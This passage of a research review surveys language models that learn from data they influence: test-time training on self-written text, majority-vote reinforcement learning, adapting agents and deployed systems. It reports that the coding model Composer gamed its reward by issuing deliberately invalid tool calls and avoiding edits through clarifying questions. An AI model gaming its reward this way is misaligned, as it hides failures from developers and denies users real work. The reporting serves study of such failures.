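In the earlier calculation, the average update at temperature 1 is zero if the sampler keeps every token, and pushes the model towards more likely tokens if it drops some. Consistent with this, dropping the unlikely tokens roughly doubled the damage. The rest of the table fits the calculation less well. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 should strengthen the push, but it reduced the damage. Top-p at 99% drops fewer tokens than at 95% but did slightly more damage, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

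The damage with every token kept was 1.45 nats, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.18. Random drift could explain part of it. But drift alone should raise the loss at a fairly steady rate, and in these runs more than half of the rise came in the last four of fifteen intervals. This acceleration suggests that the changed text was affecting later updates, which a calculation for one fixed context leaves out. A longer run might have ended as badly as the standard one.

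The repetition penalty worked best of these methods. The loss still rose by 0.88 nats, but it had almost stopped rising by the end.

### How far the text-stream results reach

One group made all these measurements, using small models with at most about 4 billion parameters. The text comes from books, and each run is tested on passages from the same book as its opening. A model that writes code or talks to users would receive different text, much of it from other people.

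Loss on human-written text is also an indirect measure of usefulness. A model whose loss rises by 3 or 6 nats has largely lost the ability to predict ordinary prose, but it is hard to know how a rise of 0.4 nats would affect the 3-billion-parameter model's answers. The same paper's shopping and household tasks measure success directly, but the agents in them train on their own actions.

### Training on a majority vote

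Test-time reinforcement learning has a shorter loop. The questions come from outside and stay the same, but nobody supplies the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the question and makes the above-average responses more likely. The updated model then answers the questions again, and its most common answers become the labels for its next update.

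Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, trained on the test questions without seeing their answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500 set. Its score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Training on its own votes pushes a model toward the winning answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and training adjusts only the logits of these two answers. If the first answer wins the vote, its logit rises by an average of η × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24η, where η is the learning rate. Plain next-token training on answers sampled at temperature 1 would leave the logit unchanged on average.

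### More votes can't correct a wrong majority

If the model in this example is right only 40% of the time, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 answers about 79% of the time, and a majority vote over 65 about 95% of the time. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the model's most likely answer, so when that answer is wrong, the label is more likely to be wrong too.

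Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. If the chance of a correct answer differs from one half by at least γ, the probability that the majority of m votes differs from the model's more likely answer is at most e^(−2mγ²). This sampling error shrinks rapidly as m grows, but the share of questions on which the more likely answer is wrong stays the same. The model generally can't identify those questions without outside information, because confident majorities look the same whether they are right or wrong.

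Repeated training then strengthens the error. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that, for a single question, majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a false but popular answer whose share of the vote grows each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which adds information that the vote lacks.

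### Collapse onto one answer

A model could also maximise its reward by giving the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All 64 responses to a problem would agree, so each would receive the full reward, even though the answer would almost always be wrong. Because every reward would equal the average for its question, GRPO would leave the model unchanged.

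Researchers have seen training runs move in the direction of this hypothetical example. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used majority-vote rewards on 1,024 training questions and tested the models on other questions. Only a model specialised in mathematics made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Zhang and colleagues also report a collapse in their training curves for majority voting, although in their results table the method performs about as well as training with correct answers.

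Rahman and colleagues link failure to weak reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. The Llama models in their study often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them, and learned little from majority votes. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked examples with explicit reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model's accuracy. Worked examples without the reasoning weren't enough, even with the same mathematical text.

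### Amplifying whatever the model already does

Mixing other requests into a training stream of mathematics problems can affect a model's behaviour outside mathematics. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) trained five small chat models by majority vote on competition mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, then tested whether the models complied with similar harmful requests that they hadn't trained on.

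They conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour is dominant. Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rate fell from 36% to 2% on one set of requests and rose from 82% to 94% on another. But a smaller Qwen model's compliance rate on the second set fell from 74% to 0%.

The way votes are counted may explain this exception. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they count as the same answer, while harmful responses vary and split their votes. Refusal could therefore be the most common answer even for a model that refuses only a quarter of the time. If so, training favours the most uniform behaviour, even when another behaviour is more frequent. That favoured safety here, but a useless stock phrase can win the vote in the same way.

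Some models learned stock phrases. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when the answer wasn't 0. Majority-vote training on mathematics alone raised its accuracy from 6.2% to 10.8%, but training on mathematics mixed with one set of harmful requests lowered it to 1.2%.

Khattar and colleagues also tested three models with 50 harmless instructions added to the mathematics problems. Training on this mix made the models more willing to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones, and reduced their gains in mathematics.

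### Why the vote often helps

Despite these failures, the average gains reported in 2026 are large. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested seven models on mathematics and science questions, in 42 combinations of model and test. Majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Their method, which also considers how similar the responses' reasoning is and how confident the model was, raised it by 21.7 points. This method can choose a correct minority answer over a wrong majority answer, but it can fail if the model is more confident in its wrong answers.

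One reason for the gains is that wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose a model answers a question 32 times. Five responses share a wrong answer, three are right, and the other 24 each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but 24 of the 32 rewards are still correct, because those 24 responses are wrong and get no reward. Mehrish and Vascon point out that this preserves part of the training signal.

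That can't be the whole explanation, because the update for this question still moves the model towards the shared wrong answer and away from the right one. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could do better than their own initial majority vote, so what they learned from other questions must be correcting such errors.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose an explanation based on whole batches. Each update combines gradients from many questions and changes weights that all the questions share. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its error points in the same direction as the errors on other questions.

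In Wilson and colleagues' main model, the correct-answer gradients from different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 with each other, on questions where the model's majority answer was right. For the errors introduced by voting, the average was at most 0.0004, no larger than for random rewards. The useful signal therefore grows much faster with batch size than the errors do. For example, if 256 questions each contribute a gradient of length 1, their sum has a length of about 41 when the average cosine is 0.022. If the directions are unrelated, the gradients mostly cancel and the length is about 16, the square root of 256.

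Across five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within measurement error. The researchers then reversed some of the correct rewards. Reversing 20% at random did not change the expected direction of the update. Reversing 20% based on response length lowered the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

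They also trained one model for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of those, about three times the rate expected from fresh sampling alone, which supports the idea that learning on some questions corrects answers to others.

The same theory allows for collapse. If a model habitually answers "0", every question shares that error, so a larger batch doesn't remove it. A model training on a stream of its own text may be vulnerable for a similar reason. Each update comes from one chunk of text, and the next chunk continues it, so successive errors could easily push the model in the same direction. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues compared the two cases directly.

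Training on votes and training on correct answers can lead to different results even when their updates agree in direction. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, but to 84.5% after training on correct answers. Across the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

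They warn that errors may build up further when a model returns to the same questions, as it routinely does in test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024. Most of their models still improved, so any accumulated errors hadn't outweighed the gains when training stopped. But the general-purpose model in Rahman and colleagues' study also improved at first, then collapsed after it had probably seen each of its 1,024 questions about 30 times.

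## Experiments with agents whose actions determine what they observe

When a model trains while acting as an agent, it may train next on its latest command, the environment's reply or a summary of its progress. Unlike self-written prose or a majority vote, the environment can supply facts the model didn't have. But the agent learns only the facts that its own commands reveal, so if it gets stuck, it may receive nothing new to train on.

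The agent that got stuck in Wang and colleagues' soap-bar example had fixed weights. Suppose it had instead trained on its own latest command every five steps. At step 10 it would have trained on "take soapbar 4 from countertop 1" and at step 15 on "put soapbar 4 in/on countertop 1". If it kept alternating between the two, all eight updates from step 10 to step 45 would have used one of these commands. Each update would have made a useless command more likely the next time it was in the same situation.

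### Repetition as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues measure how much an update repeats earlier ones by comparing their words. For each earlier update in the episode, they divide the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, then take the highest value. An exact repeat scores 1, and the two soap commands score 0.5 because they share four of eight distinct words.

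When Qwen3.5-9B trained on its own words, this overlap rose early and stayed high in the episodes the model failed, while in successful episodes it kept producing newer text. Repetition is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that training caused the failures, since the soap-bar agent got stuck without any training.

One simple response is to skip any update whose overlap with an earlier one exceeds 0.5, but this can discard useful text. Suppose the stuck agent finally issues the command "put soapbar 4 in/on garbagecan 1". This shares five of seven distinct words with the countertop version, an overlap of 0.71, so the filter would skip the one command that makes progress. (Real updates on the agent's own words also include its reasoning, so they are longer than this.)

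The researchers' own method, Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), keeps every update but gives repeated phrases less influence. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

w = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f))

To find f, the method takes every three-token sequence in the new text that includes the token, counts how often each one occurred in the episode's earlier updates, and uses the highest count. The minimum weight, w_min, is 0.05.

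Suppose two earlier updates each contained the countertop command, and treat each word as one token. The garbagecan command then gets these weights:

| Token | put | soapbar | 4 | in/on | garbagecan | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The new destination keeps its full influence on the update, while the familiar opening has a third of its usual influence.

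The method slows the reinforcement of a repeated command but doesn't stop it. If the agent issued exactly the same command in ten updates, the weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. These add up to about 2.9, so the ten repeats would count for about as much as three unweighted ones.

### Results within single episodes

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with standard errors over three random seeds. "Plain" means ordinary next-token training every five steps, and "weighted" means aTTT.

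| Training text | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 22.4 ± 0.6 | 50.7 ± 0.8 |
| One adaptation before the task | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 22.6 ± 1.7 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| Own words, plain | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 22.1 ± 1.1 | 53.1 ± 1.9 |
| Own words, weighted | 3.6 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 1.1 | 55.7 ± 1.4 |
| Observations, plain | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Observations, weighted | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 25.0 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.3 |
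| Summary, plain | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 25.5 ± 1.3 | 52.1 ± 0.8 |
| Summary, weighted | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 26.7 ± 0.6 | 54.3 ± 0.7 |

Plain training changed the success rate by between −0.7 and +3.1 percentage points compared with no updates. Weighting beat plain training in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The largest gain over no updates, 5.0 points, is seven more tasks out of 140.

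The best training text also depended on the model. Qwen3.5-9B did best when trained on its own words, although observations worked almost as well, and Gemma did best with summaries. Qwen3.5-4B reached its highest score, 5.5%, by training on observations and skipping repetitive updates. The method gives no way to choose the best text in advance.

Qwen3.5-4B still failed almost every task, and the simulator couldn't interpret 30% of its commands. Wang and colleagues conclude that the updates mainly help a model keep using its existing abilities during a long task, rather than teach it new ones.

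The second test used 150 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with up to 150 model calls per problem. Weighted training on summaries raised the share of bugs fixed from 35.6 ± 0.4% to 38.4 ± 0.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 57.8 ± 0.6% to 62.7 ± 1.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model had gained little on ALFWorld, where its updates were about a sixth as repetitive. The researchers compared weighted training only with no training, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the weighting.

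### Simpler explanations for the gains

To test whether skipping repetitive updates helps only because it reduces training, Wang and colleagues skipped the same share of updates at random. The agents did worse than with the filter that skips repetitive updates. But repetition and timing are closely linked. When Qwen3.5-4B trained on its own words, the filter skipped 97% of late updates and only 16% of early ones. Random skipping removes more early updates and keeps more late ones than the filter does, so part of the filter's benefit could come from training less towards the end.

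Training less often also helped. Qwen3.5-9B, using its own words with weighting, completed 51.0% of tasks when it updated after every step, 55.7% when it updated every five steps, and 54.5% when it updated every ten steps. The standard errors for the first and last figures are close to 3 points, so the best interval is uncertain.

Putting the same progress notes in the prompt didn't help, as the first section described, so the text alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues think the notes lose influence as newer observations fill the prompt, especially after about 30 steps. A penalty on repeated tokens during generation also didn't help, with a success rate of 49.7%, although the same kind of penalty was the most effective change to sampling in the long text streams that Luo and colleagues studied. An agent can avoid repeating words within a reply and still repeat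 the same action at every step.

Weighting had a clearer effect on the model's predictions. In failed episodes, plain training moved them far from the original model's, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) above 2.0 in later updates. With weighting, the divergence stayed below 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tried a similar repetition weighting on long text streams. It cut the damage from 2.89 to 1.56 nats, whereas randomly reducing token weights cut it only to 2.06. Repetition therefore helps identify some of the harmful text, but weighting that works well enough for about ten updates may not for a hundred.

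### Updates that persist from task to task

Wang and colleagues reset the adapter after every task. Luo and colleagues carried the updates over to later tasks, and some of their agents lost most or all of their ability to finish those tasks.

Their first test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches a fixed catalogue for a product that matches a request. Qwen3-4B went through 900 shopping episodes and trained after each one on up to 16 of its own actions, whether or not the purchase was right. The researchers then switched off the updates and tested the model on 150 shopping goals. In the "frozen actor" runs, an unchanging copy of the original model chose the actions while a second copy trained on them. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for exact success.

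| Policy | Exact success | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.160 | 0.331 |
| Closed loop | 0.105 ± 0.060 | 0.436 |
| Frozen actor | 0.180 ± 0.009 | 0.372 |
| Checked updates | 0.185 ± 0.020 | 0.382 |

The original model met 24 of the 150 goals exactly. It met about 16 after closed-loop training and 27 after training on the frozen actor's choices. Training on the frozen actor's choices beat closed-loop training in all five seeds. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five comparisons by chance about one time in 16. These results fit the earlier text experiments, where using a frozen writer removed almost all the damage.

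The mean reward was highest in the closed loop, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have wrongly thought the agent was improving. WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the request. On goals that the model didn't meet exactly, the mean reward rose from about 0.20 without updates to 0.37 in the closed loop. The model had probably learned to buy something roughly suitable more often, while becoming worse at finding exactly the right product.

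For the checked updates, the researchers collected proposed changes in a temporary copy of the model. After every 25 episodes, they kept the changes only if the copy earned a higher average reward than the current model on ten shopping goals, which happened for 10 of 180 batches. The check relied on the shop's reward, which the closed loop never used. The researchers also drew the check's goals from the same pool as the final test's and didn't keep the two sets separate, so any overlap could have made the checked updates look better than they were.

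Luo and colleagues' second test also used ALFWorld, but with Qwen3.8-27B. The model attempted 140 tasks of a kind seen in training and then 134 unseen ones, taking at most 30 actions on each. After each task, it trained on its own actions and kept the changes.

Without updates, the agent completed 86.8% of the unseen tasks. In the closed loop, two of the three seeds completed none of them at either of the two update sizes tested. The third seed completed about 83% at the smaller size and 56% at the larger, so the averages of 27.6% and 18.7% don't describe any actual run. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often such a collapse would occur.

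Checking the updates on 20 validation tasks prevented these failures. Agents with checked updates completed between 88.1% and 94.0% of the unseen tasks and kept 19 of 72 batches across the two sizes. Over all 274 tasks, however, their average success was 83% to 84%, barely above the 82.1% without updates, so it isn't clear that learning was worthwhile even with the check.

Plain training on ALFWorld did little harm when Wang and colleagues reset the adapter after each task, but most runs collapsed when Luo and colleagues kept the changes. Whether changes persisted is a likely reason for the difference, but the studies also used different models and training text. Luo and colleagues multiplied each clipped update by 8 or 16, so smaller updates might have done less damage. They also didn't include a frozen actor on ALFWorld, so it's unclear how much of the collapse came from feedback and how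 much from simply training on the model's own actions.

### Checking a robot's updates against later images

The same loop arises in robots, with images in place of text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VANE*, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose fast weights are a small bank of learned vectors, called latent prompts, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The training loss measures how well the model predicts features of the camera image eight steps later.

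VANE trains a separate copy of the prompts while the old ones continue to control the robot, because an update that took effect immediately would change the robot's movements and therefore the images used to judge the update. It proposes an update when the model's attention shifts sharply, which tends to happen when the gripper touches or closes on an object. The model then uses each version to predict what follows on four later occasions. The system adopts the copy only if its predictions are better for the parts of the image that held the model's attention, both on average and on at least three of the four occasions, and no worse for the image as a whole.

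On a simulated WidowX arm, a version with a single prompt succeeded 67.5% of the time both without updates and with immediate updates. When it proposed updates at attention shifts, it succeeded 67.3% of the time if it accepted them all, and 69.0% if it checked them and accepted only 19.4%. The check therefore seems to have helped more than the choice of when to train.

The full version gained less from updates, rising from 70.7% to 71.2%. Ji and colleagues also report that it scored 3.2 points higher than a simpler system with test-time training, but it was already 2.7 points ahead without updates.

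Results on a second simulated robot, the Google Robot, were mixed. Checked updates changed the success of four versions of the policy by −0.6 to +1.1 points, and immediate updates did about as well in three of the four. These figures are averages over four training checkpoints with no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be noise.

A proposed update can't influence its own test, because the old prompts produce the movements and therefore the images used in the check. But the check measures only prediction, so new prompts could improve predictions of the old movements' results and still lead the robot to choose worse movements.

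*Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) filters the training data before an update. Its robot predicts a future image, acts, and trains on the difference between the predicted image and the real one. The robot trains on a pair of images only if several actions sampled from the model at that step were similar. This screens out steps where the model was uncertain, but if the robot confidently repeats a failed movement, the resulting image pairs would probably pass the filter.

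### Web and tool-use agents

Some designs limit the loop by giving it very little to change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, trained an agent at every step on its current input, which included its own past actions. The only fast weights were a single vector δ, added to the network's final hidden state h before an output matrix W turns it into logits:

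logits = W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ

The added term Wδ is the same in every context, so an update can make a word more likely everywhere but can't teach the model when to use it. That is enough for the model to learn that a travel site labels its search button "Go", and it limits how much harm a feedback loop can do through these updates. The researchers reset δ at the start of every episode.

The gains were small. Success rose from 17% to 18% for Qwen2.5-14B on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitations of real websites, and from 18.5% to 20.0% on a test of function calls. Results on individual websites varied more, rising from 13% to 25% on a Reddit-style forum and falling from 20% to 16% on GitLab, a site for managing code. Since the training text always included past actions on the websites, the results don't show whether those actions helped or hurt.

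In *TT-SI* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), when a tool-using model is unsure about a request, it writes a similar practice example with an answer, trains on it, and responds to the request. The model then returns to its original weights. This prevents a longer loop because the model trains on its own text, but the update can't affect the next practice example it writes. Average accuracy on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 54.7% to 60.1%.

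### Experience in the prompt or in the weights

Prompt notes failed in Wang and colleagues' study, but weight updates aren't necessarily better in general. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared prompt notes with weight updates, using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent kept what it learned from one task to the next, and the researchers scored it on each new task before it could learn from that task.

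Without adaptation, the model completed 28.8% of tasks. Replaying past attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO, the reward-based training method from the majority-vote experiments. Combining replay with GRPO gave the best result, 51.6%. A third method, self-distillation, trained the model to match the predictions it made when it could also see a successful attempt or feedback. This lowered overall success slightly, to 27.1%, and success on the app tasks fell from 57.7% to 44.8%.

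The best prompt method kept only successful attempts, which requires a grader to identify them. Wang and colleagues' notes came only from the task in progress and didn't include information about which attempts succeeded. These differences may explain why the two studies reached opposite results.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that adapting changed what the agents chose to observe. With past attempts in the prompt, the agent looked up fewer files and instructions, because it could reuse what it had already found. In the database tasks, it also increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Self-distillation reduced querying too. When the researchers added GRPO to the prompt method, querying fell at first, then recovered.

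An agent can save time by skipping a manual it already knows, but if it stops testing its answers, it also stops collecting evidence that could show they are wrong. The prompt alone can cause this, even when the model's weights are fixed. An agent that also trained on its observations would then have less of this evidence to learn from.

### Counterparts that respond to the agent

Most of these environments follow fixed rules and reset for each task. SWE-bench Lite uses real bugs, but nobody maintains the software afterwards or objects to a bad repair. WebShop's catalogue stays the same throughout the 900 episodes, so the agent's purchases never affect what the shop sells.

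Chen and colleagues included simulated customers played by a language model. Their method raised success from 21.6% to 25.2% on airline tasks and from 43.3% to 44.9% on retail tasks. To make the scores more reliable, they set the customers to answer as predictably as possible and selected replies that followed the customers' original instructions, so that the agent couldn't mislead them. This is sensible for comparing agents, but it suppresses the agent's influence on users, which the feedback loop depends on.

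*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving the agent a counterpart that changes with it. A second language model plays a user who tries to make the agent break its rules, and adapts its attacks as the agent improves. The agent trains on these conversations and is rewarded for following the rules. Across 100 scenarios, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 27.2% to 75.2%, compared with 24.1% when examples were put in the prompt instead. Self-distillation worked much better here than in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, so the best way to adapt seems to depend heavily on the task.

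Fallah and colleagues also varied how many updates the system could keep reusing old conversations for. With a simpler reward-based method, results improved as the limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. After that many updates, the model's weights were quite different from those that had produced the old conversations, and the attacker in those conversations had adapted to the earlier model.

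An attacker looks for the agent's mistakes, so the attacker's replies tend to expose them. Ordinary users may work around the mistakes or go along with them, and then the agent's training data might contain no sign of them.

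## Observations of deployed systems that learn from data they influence

The agents in these experiments were research systems. No widely used language model is known to update its weights while answering people and keep the changes. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describe no such updates, and neither does 2026 reporting on Claude, Gemini and Grok. Companies don't have to disclose such updates, so an unannounced system is possible. Public sources do describe memory stored as text, retraining between releases, and one coding assistant that its developer retrains every few hours.

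### What public products keep

Developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026. Telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. The article presents freezing the weights as a sensible precaution, because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every piece of feedback, and well-meaning users could make it forget its earlier training. It also cites the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after them.

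Claude's memory is a separate store of text, although an assistant that remembers its user can seem to be learning from data it influences. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* describes this memory as a running summary of details such as a person's role and preferred format, which that person can view and change. The summary is private to one user and affects only the model's input, so the weights stay the same.

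User data changes the weights between releases. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic uses consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. Those conversations contain the model's own answers, which influence what people write next. This feedback loop is slow, and its results go into models that many people share. Niu and colleagues call this kind of delayed improvement "training-time amortization".

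Some customers have private weights. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers train an adapter for Gemini. The customer sets up this training as a separate job, and the adapter doesn't change by itself as people use it.

The boldest public claims concern Grok 4.20, which xAI released as a beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes weekly updates based on real-world use. Aigazine's *Grok 4.20 posts 12.11% returns in Alpha Arena trading competition* describes a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning from it and testing the result before release. Both are secondary accounts, and "learning" could mean new weights or changes to the software around the model. Even if the weights do change every week, xAI deploys the new ones only after testing them.

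In research, Google's Titans architecture has a small memory module that updates its own weights in real time. Google's HOPE model uses a related design with fast and slow layers, but it has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and one researcher told the publication Transformer that it still seemed far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that stored memories and revised instructions will spread first, because they are cheap and easy to reverse.

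### A coding assistant retrained every few hours

The closest documented case is Composer, a model in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. AI Beat covered the method in March 2026 in *The agent learns to dodge*.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It uses these to update all the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. People's interactions with the new version then supply the data for the next cycle.

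Composer learns from rewards, while test-time training uses prediction error. Each Composer update also pools data from many users and changes the model they share. The update is tested before it is used, whereas a model in test-time training uses its new weights on the very next chunk.

The speed keeps the model that generated the data nearly the same as the one in training, so the data still describe its current behaviour. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fallah and colleagues saw training become unstable for a similar reason when they reused old conversations for 50 updates.

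Cursor measured the effects with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These tests can't detect changes that the assistant has already caused in both groups, such as a habit of accepting code with less checking.

Composer also learned to game its reward. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

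Discarding broken calls from the training data can make them more common, even though a discarded example has no direct effect on the weights. Suppose a model makes a valid call on 90% of its attempts at a hard task and a broken one on the rest. Most of the valid calls lead to failure, so training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, and no penalty reverses the increase. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

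In the other case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never began to favour editing again, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

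Both failures resemble the lender that sees repayments only from applicants it approves. Composer's behaviour determined which of its attempts received a score, and training favoured attempts that avoided a bad score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated benchmark, because people who want working code will object. They describe each attempt to cheat as, in effect, a bug report. But an objection can correct the model only if it affects the reward. In the tool-call case, a user's complaint would have had no effect, because the example had been discarded.

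Cursor hopes to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which would make the loop more private. The method may also spread. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside the company.

### Clicks and patrols

Older kinds of software have learned from data they influence for much longer. Transformer describes social media feeds as the closest thing to AI that learns continuously, because they adjust to people's interests in real time. A feed can record clicks only on posts it has shown, so the posts it selects determine what it can learn. The article includes no measurements of how feeds change their users. In the simulated recommender described earlier, the researchers could measure those changes because they had built the users. Measuring them in a live feed would require a randomly chosen group of people whose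 feed didn't adapt, because rising accuracy could mean either that the feed had learned people's interests or that it had changed them.

Predictive policing has a similar gap in its records. The software forecasts crime locations from past crime records, police patrol those places, and what they find is used in the next forecast. The three police captains in an earlier example started with faulty predictions, but *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that the loop can go wrong even if every record is accurate.

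Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of visiting an area therefore equals its share of all crimes recorded so far.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely, from all in A to all in B. If it starts with many balls, the split stays close to where it began. Two areas of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents, so the first would keep receiving about 62% of patrols even if their crime rates were equal.

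In the urn model, if the two areas' crime rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually receives every patrol. With rates of 10% and 11%, a split in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second area on only 52% of days.

The runaway can take a very long time, however. If each area starts with 100 records and none expire, average growth at those rates would take about 370 years of daily visits to move the patrols from an even split to 60:40. The runaway is faster when the gap in crime is wider or the software discards old records. In the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and the crime rates came from estimates of drug use in Oakland.

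The table gives the share of patrols that went to the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents. The last column comes from their formula for an urn without forgetting, in which crimes that residents report count as much as those police discover.

| Compared with | Share in proportion to crime | Police discoveries only | Discoveries and residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with the second most incidents | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
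| A randomly chosen area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Residents' crime reports act as outside data because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. They stop the runaway feedback but leave a smaller error. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas and that patrols don't affect how much they report. These assumptions are probably too optimistic.

The researchers also found a way to correct the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system drops 90% of the crimes police discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. If both areas have a crime rate of 10%, 100 days of patrols would lead to an average of nine discoveries in A and one in B. After the correction, each area contributes an average of 0.9 records, matching their equal crime rates.

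They then simulated PredPol, software that the Los Angeles police were using at the time, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. In 300 one-year runs, its patrol rates varied wildly and didn't settle near the correct split within the year. With the correction, the rates varied around the correct split. This is strong evidence of how the loop works, but it comes from mathematics and simulation, so it doesn't show how far real patrols drifted.

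PredPol refits a simple statistical model to old records and doesn't train on its own output. An agent that trains on its observations still has the same weakness, because its actions affect what it observes. The correction for PredPol requires knowing how likely each police visit was. An agent could record the probability of each command, but dropping the results of common commands would leave it very little to learn from in a short task.

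### Model-written pages in search results

When ChatGPT or Gemini searches the web, it can also retrieve a page that the same model wrote. This loop changes the model's weights only if the system also trains on what it retrieves, as Hardt and Sun's nearest-neighbour method does with a fixed database. None of the products above is known to train on what it retrieves from live web searches.

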